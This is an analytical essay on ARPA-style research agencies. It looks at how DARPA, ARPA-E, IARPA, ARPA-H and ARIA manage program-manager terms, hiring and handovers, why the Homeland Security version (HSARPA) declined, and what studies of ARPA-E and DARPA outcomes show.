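ARPA-E's own project choices would be better evidence. Goldstein and Kearney measured the share of its projects that a strict ranking would have rejected, but their data end in 2015, before anyone in the White House had proposed closing the agency. ARPA-E already has most of the records needed to measure that share for later years. If it has fallen sharply since 2017, the budget fights may have made the agency's directors more cautious, but if it has held steady, they have kept at least some of their willingness to back disputed ideas.

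## Can other agencies recruit program managers and replace them every few years?

Most of the managers whose choices Goldstein and Kearney studied have probably left ARPA-E by now. Because managers serve three-year terms, the agency has to keep finding people who will take the same risks and who will give up a good job for a temporary one.

DARPA thinks the trouble is worth it, and calls short tenure and constant rotation probably the most important contributors to its continuing innovation. A fixed term gives people a sense of urgency and is supposed to stop them from settling in. Stefanie Tompkins, who then ran one of DARPA's offices, said that people who stay in one place become risk-averse and start refining their work when they should be throwing it out. Managers who inherit a program also have no loyalty to it, so they find it easier to cut the parts that aren't working. The prospect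 of leaving in four or five years also puts off applicants who mainly want security.

DARPA values newcomers partly because they will try ideas that failed before, but replacing managers so often also loses knowledge of why those ideas failed. In *DARPA*, an account of his years as a manager there, Ranka (2019) recalls that most of the ideas people brought to the agency as new had come up repeatedly, and that experienced managers knew they had fundamental flaws. Without that knowledge, some new managers will succeed with ideas a veteran would never have tried, while others will spend millions relearning why an idea doesn't work. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happens.

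### How many people does an agency need?

If every manager serves a full term, the share who leave each year is one divided by the length of the term in years. Five-year terms mean replacing 20% of the managers every year, and three-year terms mean replacing a third. The estimates for DARPA fall within this range. The office director put annual turnover at 25%, which implies an average stay of four years, while Ranka puts it at about 20%, which implies five.

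The table shows how many managers three agencies would have to hire each year, using the staff numbers that Bonvillian gives.

| Agency | Managers | Hires a year, three-year terms | Four-year terms | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | About 100 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| IARPA | About 25 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| ARPA-E | About 15 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A small agency needs fewer program managers than DARPA, but bad luck in hiring affects it more. Tompkins said that about 30% of DARPA's new managers turn out to be "amazing", and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. If the same is true at ARPA-E, which hires five people a year on three-year terms, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of a year's recruits will be amazing. That would happen about one year in six, whereas at DARPA, with 25 hires a year, it would almost never happen. The 30% was an informal remark, and another agency might do better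 or worse. But since an ARPA-E manager typically creates only one program, a disappointing group of recruits would mean several disappointing programs.

### Who will take the job?

DARPA can hire very quickly once it has found someone. Ranka, a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with little management experience, started work three weeks after his interview with the head of the agency. Joshua Elliott told Statecraft that he was about to take a year's leave from the University of Chicago to run a start-up when a DARPA manager he had met only once called and asked him to interview. The interview was mainly a practice pitch for a program. Elliott says that nine times out of ten, new managers end up running a different program from the one they pitched, or a modified version of it, so the pitch mostly tests how a candidate thinks.

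The special hiring rules that DARPA and ARPA-E have make this speed possible. A government can give a new agency the same rules, but it can't as easily supply the contacts. According to DARPA, quite a few of its managers had previously worked on research it funded, so its programs help it find people to run later ones. Where experts were scarce, DARPA also helped train them. Bonvillian cites its support for the first university computer science departments. A new agency has to recruit before it has done any of this. It can hire former DARPA managers as leaders, as IARPA did when it chose Lisa Porter as its first head, but it still has to find most of its managers itself.

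DARPA acknowledges that talented people take a pay cut to work there, even with its special hiring rules. It attracts them with the resources to pursue ideas they may have championed for years, and some also want to serve their country. A health or energy agency's mission can inspire people too. But the size of the pay cut will vary widely by field, and it will be hardest to persuade people to accept one when private companies are bidding for their skills.

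The job may help a manager's later career. Azoulay and colleagues describe it as a stepping stone and list former DARPA managers who went on to prominent posts. Pradeep Khosla became chancellor of the University of California, San Diego, and Robert Taylor founded the computer science laboratory at Xerox's PARC research center. These are some of the best-known alumni, so their careers don't show what usually happens. A new agency has no such alumni, so its first managers take a risk on the agency's reputation as well as on their own programs.

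Despite its reputation, DARPA has had trouble finding the right people. In Issues in Science and Technology, Paschkewitz and Patt recall that one of their toughest challenges as DARPA leaders was recruiting "lateral thinkers", people who can carry a technical idea from one industry to another or from research into use. They blame employers for the shortage. Most universities penalize time spent on anything except publishing, and most companies can't calculate a return on curiosity, so few people build careers that would prepare them for the job.

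Employers also have to let these people leave and, ideally, take them back. Paschkewitz and Patt suggest using some federal research money to send academics into industry for a year and to bring industry researchers into universities on paid sabbaticals. They admit that employers would be hard to persuade. An ARPA asks more of employers, because its managers are away for at least three years and return with few new papers. The agency gets new people on a regular schedule partly because universities and companies put up with their absence.

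ARIA, the UK's agency, has found the same scarcity. Its *How we found our new Programme Directors* describes the role as unusual and multidisciplinary, which makes "the right people hard to find." ARIA asked candidates what they would do with £50 million to bring about a bold scientific or technical advance, and found eight people for its second group. So an agency outside defense and outside the United States can fill the posts, though it is too early to know how good the eight are.

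### Security clearances

IARPA's intelligence mission makes slow hiring hard to avoid. Its managers need a high-level security clearance before they can begin, which Bonvillian reports takes several months and sometimes more than a year. By then a good candidate may have taken another job.

The delay matters more when terms are short. If an agency looks for a replacement only after a manager leaves, the share of time that a post stands empty is

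vacant share = waiting time ÷ (waiting time + length of term)

If filling a post takes a year and each manager stays for four, the post is empty one year in five, so an agency with 25 posts would have five vacancies on average. Cutting the wait to six months would reduce that to fewer than three. IARPA can avoid most of these vacancies by choosing successors well before it needs them, but it then has to persuade people to commit a year in advance to a job that may last only three or four years.

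### How do new managers fail?

DARPA wanted managers with ambitious ideas, a sense of urgency and the ability to communicate. Elliott says it gave little thought to management experience and often hired academics, whom he calls "the opposite of management experience." This is risky because the job consists largely of managing. A DARPA program can bring together 200 people every six months, and its manager may join working calls five times a week.

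Some managers fail because they misunderstand a problem or misjudge where a field is going, as Elliott did with software that language models made obsolete. He was also slow to learn the human side of the work and took on too many programs, mistakes that had more to do with the job itself. He says that someone trying to run eight programs and hand over fourteen technologies will start to neglect things, even with a very good support team.

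Fixed terms create the urgency that DARPA values, but they can also leave program managers too busy to manage anything properly. Elliott says that managers start thinking about their next program as soon as they have sold the last one, because they have only four to six years. With a shorter term, a manager who needs a year to learn how to run a program has used up a third of a three-year appointment.

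An agency could reduce these failures by matching people to programs. Elliott distinguishes visionaries, who are good at starting new fields, from organizers, who can finish developing a half-developed idea. The agency could also train people before they arrive. Elliott and Benjamin Reinhardt of Speculative Technologies have set up Brains, a program that trains and mentors future ARPA managers and people who want to found research nonprofits. Short contracts can limit the damage. Ranka's first contract at DARPA was for two years, after which the agency could decline to renew it.

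### What happens when a manager leaves?

DARPA program managers often leave before the programs they started end. Ranka says managers typically stay for three to five years, while programs typically run for four to six. Winning approval can take from a few weeks to a few years, and choosing the teams and getting them under contract takes about six months more. When a manager leaves, someone else takes over the program. Ranka observes that people don't usually join DARPA to run other people's programs, although it is part of the job.

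Some technologies need several programs in a row, but each new manager can choose to fund something else. If a technology needs four successive managers, and each new one has a 50% chance of continuing it, the chance that it survives all three handovers is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

Turnover is partly meant to end programs, though this can seem wasteful. The result depends on how well new managers can tell good technologies from bad ones. If each new manager continues 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, about 51% of the good ones survive three handovers and fewer than 1% of the bad ones do. An agency might accept that to avoid the risk of spending a decade on a hopeless technology because its inventor was still in charge. But it would lose about half of its good long-term technologies. The calculation also treats every ending as final, although a company may pick up the work or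 a later manager may revive it.

Bonvillian describes three ways IARPA tries to keep good work going. Managers often recruit their own replacements, contract staff who support successive managers serve as the agency's memory, and some programs lay the groundwork for the next. IARPA organized its quantum computing research as a sequence of technical milestones so that one manager could take over where another had stopped.

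These methods give up some of the benefits of turnover. A manager who picks a successor will probably pick someone who believes in the program, which makes it more likely to survive and less likely to be reassessed. Contract staff who remember why an idea failed can save a new manager from repeating the mistake, but they can also discourage the manager from trying an idea that could now work. Planning programs in sequence avoids both problems, but the agency has to know roughly what the steps are. That is easier when researchers broadly agree on what has to come next, as they may in quantum computing, than in a field nobody has explored.

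Agencies also have to pass on their habits to new managers. Azoulay and colleagues point out that new managers at ARPA-E learn what kind of risk their colleagues expect by pitching their programs to existing managers and later having to justify their choice of projects to the agency's leaders. Former managers help too, by keeping up the agency's reputation.

#### A handover at ARIA

ARIA's first managers joined in October 2023, according to ARIA's *Programme Directors*, so the agency is only now reaching the end of its first three-year terms. It has already had one important handover, in early 2026, when David "davidad" Dalrymple passed the Safeguarded AI program to Nora Ammann after leading it for almost three years. The program develops mathematical methods for giving assurance about how AI systems will behave.

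According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Ammann had helped shape the program from the start as its science and technology lead. She also inherited its research teams. This makes the work much more likely to continue than if ARIA had hired an outsider with their own idea.

The program is nonetheless turning toward cybersecurity, which ARIA attributes to faster progress in AI than it had expected. The new manager may have had little to do with the change, because ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists the program among those the agency was already reshaping in the year to March 2026. One handover to an insider can't show how ARIA will cope when several managers leave at once.

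ARIA could soon be short of program managers for seven months. Its first group's three-year terms began in October 2023 and end this month, and its third group isn't due to start until May 2027. The second group, in place since April 2025, will still be there. ARIA could avoid the shortage by extending some of the first group's terms, which it can do by up to two years.

### How long should a term be?

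Longer terms mean fewer handovers. A technology that needs 15 years of support would have five managers if terms last three years, but only three if they last five. If each successor has a one in two chance of continuing it, the longer terms raise its chance of surviving from one in 16 to one in four. They also give managers more time to run a program after designing it, and reduce the number of people the agency has to find. But the agency gets new ideas less often and keeps bad managers for longer, unless it can decline to renew them partway through.

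Nobody knows how long program managers should serve. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues listed varying managers' tenure among the easiest evaluations for existing ARPAs to run. No published study appears to have done so since, or to have measured whether managers with longer terms get better results. DARPA staff's claim that short terms create urgency is plausible, but all of them worked under the same tenure rule.

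ARIA's extensions will produce terms of different lengths, but they won't be a fair test of term length if ARIA gives the extra years to managers who are already doing well. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning new managers to three-year or five-year terms. If it hired five managers a year, it would have only 20 in the experiment after four years, and it would then have to wait for their programs to produce results. DARPA could enroll 20 in a single year.

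### Departures nobody planned

All of this assumes that managers leave on schedule, which politics has made less certain at ARPA-H. The agency announced its first managers in May 2023, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director removed by Trump administration*. Less than two years later, its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, began large staff cuts. The department's workforce fell 19%, from 92,620 employees in 2024 to 75,134 in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*.

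In February 2025 the federal health agencies fired thousands of probationary workers, who are mostly recent hires. An ARPA with three-year terms is vulnerable to such cuts because about a third of its managers are always in their first year. A year later, ARPA-H laid off at least 15 employees in the same week that it received $1.5 billion for 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. It isn't clear whether any were program managers, but anyone thinking of leaving a tenured post for a job at ARPA-H now has to consider that it might not last three years.

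ARPA-H also lost its director when the Trump administration fired Renee Wegrzyn on February 14, 2025, more than a year before her four-year term was due to end, according to *ARPA-H Director Fired by Trump Administration* (McKenzie, 2025). A department spokesman said that agencies' leaders often change to align with a new president's priorities. The deputy's post was also vacant. Jason Roos ran the agency as acting director until October. *US Taps Ex-Defense Official to Run Health Moonshot Agency* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the administration chose Alicia Jackson that month, a health technology entrepreneur who had worked for the Defense Department.

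ARIA replaced its chief executive more calmly. Ilan Gur announced in June 2025 that he would leave after almost three years, and told Sifted (*UK moonshot factory ARIA loses CEO Ilan Gur after three years*, 2025) that the role was "always designed to be time-bound." Kathleen Fisher, who had run one of DARPA's offices, took over in February 2026. ARIA's chair says hundreds of highly qualified people applied.

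The arguments for giving program managers fixed terms don't automatically apply to the head of an agency. When a manager leaves, one or two programs are at risk. A new head can change how every program works, as Heilmeier and Tether did at DARPA, and usually has the final say over which new ones go ahead. Waiting for those decisions is hardest on managers who have only a few years. Someone who joined ARPA-H on a three-year term just before Wegrzyn's dismissal would have worked under an acting director for more than a fifth of that term.

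## Why did the Homeland Security version decline?

HSARPA, the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the oldest of the main agencies modeled on ARPA, and the officials above it have changed its purpose several times. They first had it manage nearly all of their outside research, then reduced it to a small office for high-risk projects. A later official tried to rebuild it, but a new administration moved away from it.

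### What the law gave it

Congress created HSARPA in the Homeland Security Act of November 2002, which also set up the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the agency has many of DARPA's powers. It can use special hiring rules taken from a defense act, appoint people for up to five years before any extension, and invite proposals on particular vulnerabilities. Its director was also to run an Acceleration Fund for Research and Development of Homeland Security Technologies, for which Congress authorized $500 million in fiscal year 2003.

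The law didn't require HSARPA to resemble DARPA. Only one of the agency's three original duties was to promote "revolutionary changes" in technology. The others were to develop, test and deploy critical technologies and to speed up prototypes that would fix known weaknesses. An agency could do both without taking many risks. Through 2005, the law also set aside at least 10% of the authorized fund for port and waterway security work agreed with the Coast Guard. It put HSARPA's director under the under secretary for science and technology, who runs the department's research directorate.

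An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later. For 2004, the department requested $350 million for the fund, almost half of the directorate's $803 million. Morgan (2003), in *Research and Development in the Department of Homeland Security*, explained that HSARPA would manage projects within the directorate's existing subject areas, such as defenses against biological weapons, rather than be a separate program. So HSARPA's managers were not free to spend the $350 million on whatever ideas they found promising. In June 2003, seven months after the act, the administration still had not announced a director.

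### The early years

HSARPA's first director, David Bolka, was a retired Navy man who had worked at Bell Laboratories and Lucent. In early 2004 he told Government Executive (*Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision*) that the agency's name was "a little bit of an unfortunate title" because it made everybody think of DARPA. He said only about 10% of HSARPA's work was comparable to DARPA's. The directorate was putting about 90% of its resources into immediate problems, and he expected that to change in four or five years, probably after he had left.

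Bolka's colleagues included Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA program manager whom the Learning Agency names as a key leader in launching HSARPA. Bonvillian reports that many of the early staff came from DARPA and that much of the early staff left in frustration. He says the directorate placed HSARPA within a more traditional budget and policy office instead of letting it be a separate operating unit.

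*The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* (Shea and Morgan, 2009) describes the arrangement differently. A planning and budget office held the money, which was divided by subject. Three other offices managed the projects: one for work inside the government, HSARPA for work outside it, and a third for systems engineering and prototypes. HSARPA's head reported directly to the under secretary, as the law required, and so did the head of the budget office.

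On either account, HSARPA's managers lacked control of the money. A project manager reported to HSARPA's director but got funding from a portfolio manager in another office, who had only indirect authority over the project. The two chains of command met only in the under secretary's office. The arrangement had some advantages, since a portfolio manager could move money between government laboratories and outside researchers, but it split the job that DARPA gives to a single program manager.

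HSARPA also had too much ordinary work to do. Shea and Morgan write that some scientists had expected it to fund high-risk research, but the directorate used HSARPA for essentially all its outside research, most of which was conventional and only moderately risky.

### Smaller, but more like DARPA

By 2006 Congress had lost patience with the whole directorate. The Senate Appropriations Committee called it "a rudderless ship without a clear way to get back on course". Its House counterpart reported that many parts of DHS doubted the directorate's value to them or didn't know what it did.

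Jay Cohen, who became under secretary that August, reorganized the directorate into six research divisions. He set up teams in which officials from DHS's operating agencies identified what they needed, and he planned to spend half of the budget on meeting those needs with technology that could be delivered within three years. The divisions took over most of the outside research, and HSARPA became part of a new Office of Innovation with two programs for high-risk work, Homeland Innovative Prototypical Solutions and High Impact Technology Solutions.

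The table uses Shea and Morgan's budget figures. These figures exclude later cancellations of unspent money and, for 2006, a new office for detecting nuclear materials. Part of the drop in 2007 occurred because programs moved elsewhere in the department.

| Fiscal year | Whole directorate | Office of Innovation, including HSARPA | Office's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $554 million | Did not exist | – |
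| 2004 | $918 million | Did not exist | – |
| 2005 | $1,116 million | Did not exist | – |
| 2006 | $1,184 million | Did not exist | – |
| 2007 | $883 million | $38 million | 4.3% |
| 2008 | $830 million | $33 million | 4.0% |
| 2009 | $933 million | $33 million | 3.5% |
| 2010 (request) | $968 million | $44 million | 4.5% |

The amount of DARPA-like work may have hardly changed, even though HSARPA no longer managed nearly all of the directorate's outside research. If 10% of the $350 million requested for 2004 was comparable to DARPA's work, as Bolka's estimate suggests, that was $35 million, about the same as the Office of Innovation's whole budget in 2008. The comparison is rough, since the $350 million was only a request and Bolka was speaking loosely, but HSARPA seems to have lost mostly the conventional research that had made it unlike DARPA.

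The new HSARPA was closer to the ARPA model but too small for it. Cohen's directorate aimed to spend 10% of its budget on high-risk work, but the Office of Innovation never received half of that in these years. Shea and Morgan warned that high-risk research needs a large and lasting commitment, because most programs fail and an agency may have to fund many before one succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that each program cost $5 million a year. A budget of $33 million would support six. If each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that all six would fail is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Even with a 30% chance of success, the top of the range that Adam Russell gives for ARPA programs, the chance that all six would fail is about 12%. An under secretary who served two or three years could easily leave before HSARPA had anything to show Congress.

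### Rebuilding and retreat

The Obama administration's first budget request would have raised the Office of Innovation's funding by a third. The administration chose Tara O'Toole as under secretary, and Bonvillian reports that she worked to reestablish HSARPA between 2009 and 2013. His 2018 article treats HSARPA as a newer ARPA clone than its founding date implies, because it had never been properly set up the first time.

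The rebuilt agency had a wide range of duties. In 2016, DHS's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency* described the agency's aim as revolutionary changes in technology, but also promised "front-line products" for border officers, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard, airport security, and state and local responders. The agency's managers covered borders, chemical and biological defense, cybersecurity, explosives and infrastructure, much the same subjects that Cohen had moved from HSARPA to his divisions.

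One manager's entry in DHS's *HSARPA Program Managers* covered eight topics, including counterfeit goods, invasive species, pollen forensics and tunnel detection. Some of these may have been small projects, but the list looks more like a set of requests from customs and border officers than a program built around one ambitious goal. Joshua Elliott found that a DARPA manager with eight programs would start to neglect things. In 2015 Congress also made HSARPA responsible for technology to investigate child exploitation and human trafficking, which had little to do with the rest of the agency's work.

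The first Trump administration moved away from HSARPA, according to Bonvillian. In October 2018, DHS's Science and Technology Directorate was reorganizing into four main offices. Walsh (2018) reports in *New Approach to DHS' Science and Tech Unit To Make Agency More Agile* that the change was meant to help the directorate work faster and get new capabilities quickly to the people who needed them. The directorate's acting head, William Bryan, also wanted to use existing technology, according to Defense Daily's *Acting DHS S&T Chief Reorganizing, Revitalizing Directorate*. Relying on existing technology can be a sensible way to equip border officers, but it leaves less work for an agency meant to develop technology that nobody else will.

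The directorate changed direction again in 2025. It halted all its grants and cooperative agreements that spring, according to Washington Technology's *DHS cancels S&T grants under a new mission focus for the directorate* (2025). The law lets HSARPA pay for research through grants, cooperative agreements or contracts, so only contracts were left. HSToday's *Science and Technology Directorate Shares 2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a renewed emphasis on border security.

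Congress never repealed the law that created HSARPA, and the agency still exists. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was planning to hire staff for biosurveillance, the monitoring of biological threats. The directorate also wanted new testing sites and partnerships with industry. Biosurveillance could suit an ARPA if its managers had time and money to try new methods, but hiring for it doesn't mean DHS has returned to the DARPA model.

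### What went wrong?

People who admire DARPA tend to blame HSARPA's decline on its lack of independence, but its history supports this only if independence means control over its own work and money. In 2006 HSARPA lost its place as one of the directorate's main offices, yet its research became more like DARPA's. Its higher position had been of little use while another office controlled the money and the directorate assigned it all kinds of routine projects.

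Many of those projects came from the pressure to protect the country quickly after September 2001. But a crisis doesn't have to push an agency into short-term work, since DARPA was also founded in a hurry, after Sputnik. The two agencies differed partly in who else could do the routine work. DARPA could leave it to the military services, which had large development budgets. HSARPA's customers had much smaller budgets. According to Morgan, the Secret Service spent $1.1 million on research in 2002 and the Customs Service about $5 million. The Coast Guard requested $22 million for 2004. When these agencies needed a better detector or camera, they had good reason to want the research directorate to pay for it.

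The final users were also scattered. In *Deploying Homeland Security Technology*, Link and Henrich (2003) argued that the DARPA model was wrong for the department from the start. They believed the model worked only if an agency could define its need, describe a device that would meet it, and say when the device would be required, and that homeland security met none of these conditions. They also described DARPA as the market for the technologies it requests.

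This describes DARPA poorly, since DARPA openly calls for ideas and relies on outside buyers. But Link and Henrich were right to worry about getting technology into use. They cited the Baltimore fire of 1904, when fire crews arrived from New York, Philadelphia and Washington with hoses that didn't fit the city's hydrants. About 2,500 buildings burned. Better hoses would not have helped without a common standard, and HSARPA had no authority to make local fire departments agree on one. Link and Henrich wanted a separate institute to bring researchers together to work on such standards.

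A new and disordered department made all of this harder. DHS could not produce adequate estimates of its research spending for 2003, and a later revision lowered the estimate of the directorate's 2005 basic research spending from $132 million to $55 million. An agency can't easily protect money for risky projects if its parent department doesn't know how much is being spent. But disorder doesn't explain why HSARPA stayed small. In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee said it was "pleased with the rapid progress" in the directorate, yet the following year the Office of Innovation's budget fell from $38 million to $33 million.

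Lack of money explains those later years better than it explains the beginning. HSARPA had plenty of money to manage before 2006, but little freedom in how to use it. Its budget was small after that, though it had more control over the spending. The department could have afforded more. DHS has requested $118.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. If it gave HSARPA the same share that DARPA would receive of the Senate's defense bill, the agency would have about $560 million a year, slightly more than Congress authorized for the fund in 2003.

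The under secretaries had more influence over HSARPA than Bolka did. He seemed content to leave the ambitious work to a successor, but he still hoped to build something similar to DARPA, and he didn't control the directorate's priorities. Cohen and the under secretary who followed him both tried to make HSARPA more like DARPA, but neither version lasted. The law gave each new under secretary wide freedom to change HSARPA's work, since it set no minimum for high-risk research and guaranteed no budget.

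HSARPA's early failure to become another DARPA therefore seems to have come mainly from having to run a department's ordinary research with money that somebody else controlled. Under secretaries who later wanted a real ARPA could create one for a while, but they couldn't make their successors keep it. The evidence is mostly budgets and organization charts, along with a brief account by Bonvillian, who declined to evaluate the agency because of its troubled history. None of it establishes that HSARPA's research was bad. A conventional research office may have been more useful to border officers in 2004 than a second DARPA would have been.

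### How did IARPA avoid this?

IARPA also has a security mission and government customers. The table compares it with HSARPA before Cohen's reorganization.

| | HSARPA, 2003–2006 | IARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Nearly all of its directorate's outside research | High-risk research |
| Control of money | Portfolio managers in another office | Program managers, within approved budgets |
| Customers | DHS agencies, state and local officials, first responders | Intelligence agencies |
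| First director | A former Navy and industry manager who saw little resemblance to DARPA | A former DARPA program manager who set out to copy it |
| Parent organization | Department created in 2002 | Office opened in 2005 |

Comparing HSARPA with DARPA and IARPA rules out some simple explanations. HSARPA had a security mission and a government customer, but these were not enough to make it work like DARPA. A new parent organization doesn't necessarily ruin an ARPA either, since IARPA's parent was only about two years old when IARPA began. IARPA also had the disadvantage of slow security clearances.

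Customer involvement cannot be harmful in itself, since IARPA's customers help review its programs. But IARPA exists for high-risk research, while HSARPA also had to meet the everyday needs of the customers who asked it for help. This fits the view that HSARPA's assignment was the problem.

But two agencies can't settle the matter, especially when they differ in so many ways. IARPA's success might owe more to Lisa Porter, its first director, than to its structure. IARPA also had fewer and more similar customers than HSARPA. Its parent was an office that coordinates intelligence agencies, while HSARPA's was a department trying to absorb laboratories and programs from several others. IARPA started about five years later, so its founders could learn from what had happened at HSARPA. Much of the evidence that IARPA works well comes from its own director.

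HSARPA's records might allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could count how many of its projects produced something that DHS agencies used in each of three groups: those begun before 2006, under Cohen, and during the rebuilding after 2009. The department and many of the customers would be the same across the groups, but HSARPA's duties and its control over money would differ. Projects from the high-risk years should fail more often, so researchers would also have to look for a few large successes among them.

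## What do studies of ARPA agencies show so far?

Researchers have made comparisons like this at ARPA-E, whose awards, papers and patents they can trace in public records, and to a lesser extent at DARPA. They found that ARPA-E's projects produce more patents than similar projects elsewhere in the Department of Energy. There is much less evidence that the companies involved do better as businesses. Researchers have also struggled to tell how much of the projects' success ARPA-E caused and how much came from choosing good projects.

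### ARPA-E and the rest of the Energy Department

The National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E in 2017 had its consultant, Anna Goldstein, compare the agency's awards with those of two other Department of Energy offices. The Office of Science pays for basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) pays for applied work. Goldstein left out projects led by national laboratories.

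| Funder | Awards with at least one publication | Awards with at least one patent | Funding per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2 million |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1 million |
| EERE | 18% | 5% | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E awards produced more publications than Office of Science awards because they were larger and lasted slightly longer. When Goldstein controlled for size, duration, recipient type and year, the two published at the same rate. That is still a good result for ARPA-E, since producing scientific knowledge is the Office of Science's main job. ARPA-E's lead in patents is more striking. The odds that an ARPA-E award led to a patent were about three times those for an EERE award, and later patents were more likely to cite its results.

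But Goldstein's adjustments did not include the type of technology, which seems to matter a great deal. In BEEST, ARPA-E's program on car batteries, 60% of projects had produced a patent, while most of the agency's programs had not produced any. If batteries are easier to patent than other energy technologies, a funder with many battery projects will look more inventive than one with few. The patents also took four years on average, and most of ARPA-E's projects were less than four years old.

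GRIDS, the grid storage program, did well. Every project had produced a patent, a publication or some commercial result, such as further funding. These measures don't show whether any team got close to $100 per kilowatt-hour.

Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018), in *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy*, studied which of nearly 4,000 awards the department made between 2010 and 2015, mostly to businesses and universities, led to both a publication and a patent. In an earlier version, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2017) reported that the odds of producing both were at least five times higher for ARPA-E's awards than for similar awards from the rest of the department.

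Odds are close to probability when an outcome is rare. If 2% of the other awards produced both a publication and a patent, odds five times as high would mean about 9% of ARPA-E's did. Most ARPA-E awards would still not have produced both. According to ITIF (2018), a think tank that focuses on innovation policy, ARPA-E's projects averaged 0.52 patents and 2.42 publications each. A small share of projects probably accounts for most of the patents, since only 13% of awards in the analysis for the National Academies had led to one.

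This paper appears to use many of the same awards as that analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. Its results could also reflect the kind of research ARPA-E funds rather than the ARPA model. Basic research offices rarely produce patents and applied research offices publish less, so a funder that works between them should produce both papers and patents more often, even if it chose its projects by peer review. The result is good evidence that this kind of research can be productive, but weaker evidence that program managers are the reason.

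### Did ARPA-E's startups do better?

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) looked at business results as well as patents, because a company can have many patents and no customers. The study followed 25 startups that received ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compared them with other young American companies in cleantech, meaning products that do less environmental damage than the usual ones. Its 1,287 companies included some that EERE had funded and some that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly "encouraged".

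ARPA-E's startups were ahead before the agency funded them. By the end of 2009, 56% had raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected companies, and 56% had filed for a patent, compared with 38%. To account for this, Goldstein and her co-authors matched companies by age, branch of cleantech, and whether they already had any patents or venture capital. This left 238 companies, including 23 of ARPA-E's. They then adjusted for the remaining differences in age, patents and money raised.

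The table compares ARPA-E's startups with similar companies that neither ARPA-E nor EERE had funded. The ranges for sale and survival follow from the paper's estimates and standard errors.

| Outcome | ARPA-E startups compared with similar companies | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | 2.2 times as many | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | 1.9 times as much | 0.7 to 5.1 |
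| Odds of being bought or going public | 0.7 times as high | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Odds of surviving to the end of 2019 | 1.4 times as high | 0.4 to 4.8 |

Only the difference in patents is statistically significant. Companies that ARPA-E rejected did not patent more than other cleantech companies, and neither did companies that EERE funded. This makes it unlikely that ARPA-E simply attracts inventive applicants, or that any federal grant would have had the same effect. But ARPA-E's program directors may have been good at choosing companies that were about to invent something. They could also have encouraged companies to patent inventions that those companies would have made anyway, since the agency celebrates patents and its directors can change or end an award.

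The study was too small to establish whether ARPA-E's startups did better in business than similar companies, although Physics Today reported that they did not. The study's best estimate is that they raised nearly twice as much venture capital, a gap almost as large as the one in patents. The amounts vary so much from company to company that a real advantage of this size could easily go undetected among 23 startups. Goldstein and colleagues call the result tentative.

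ARPA-E's startups did significantly better than the companies it had rejected, which raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as other similar companies. One explanation is that ARPA-E attracts companies with risky, expensive plans, and its awards help the ones it picks catch up with the rest of the industry. Another is that ARPA-E was good at identifying weak companies. The rejected companies in the study may also have been unusual. They came from a list of 100 unfunded projects whose applicants had agreed to let ARPA-E publish a description of their technology, and companies that were short of investors had the most reason to agree.

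The timing was bad for any energy startup, because venture capitalists had begun to leave the field shortly before ARPA-E made these awards. More than half of the companies in the study were manufacturers, which need a lot of capital. Later groups may have done better. Still, the lack of an early customer is a plausible reason why startups could double their patents without clearly improving their chances of survival or sale. ARPA-E managers and former officials told Physics Today that bringing the inventions to market would take other government programs and market incentives. Goldstein and her co-authors suggested targeted government purchases and more money for demonstrations.

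### DARPA's awards at one university

There is less quantitative research on DARPA, partly because the agency has not cooperated. Piore, Colatat and Reynolds (2015), in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, asked DARPA for data on its projects and the people who worked on them. DARPA refused, saying its work should be judged by its contribution to the armed forces.

The researchers instead used records from their own university, MIT, and linked its outside research awards from 1997 to 2008 to patents and new companies. The table shows their figures for DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The average awards are calculated from their totals.

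| Funder | Awards | Average award | Awards leading to a patent | Funding per patent | Funding per startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 519 | $2.1 million | 12.9% | $7.1 million | $54.5 million |
| NSF | 2,988 | $0.6 million | 3.0% | $6.5 million | $83.6 million |
| NIH | 2,645 | $1.5 million | 3.1% | $21.9 million | $282.5 million |

The table in Piore and colleagues' paper doesn't support their claim that DARPA did better than the other agencies on every measure. A DARPA award was about four times as likely as an NSF award to lead to a patent, but it was also nearly four times as large. NSF did slightly better per dollar. DARPA produced more startups per dollar, but this advantage depends on small numbers. Each agency had 20 startups, and without seven of DARPA's, the cost per startup would have been about the same.

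These preliminary figures do not adjust for the field of research. A DARPA project in electronics and an NSF project in pure mathematics each count as one award, although the mathematics project is much less likely to lead to a patent. MIT is also an unusually strong research university with an active office for licensing inventions, so the figures may differ at other universities.

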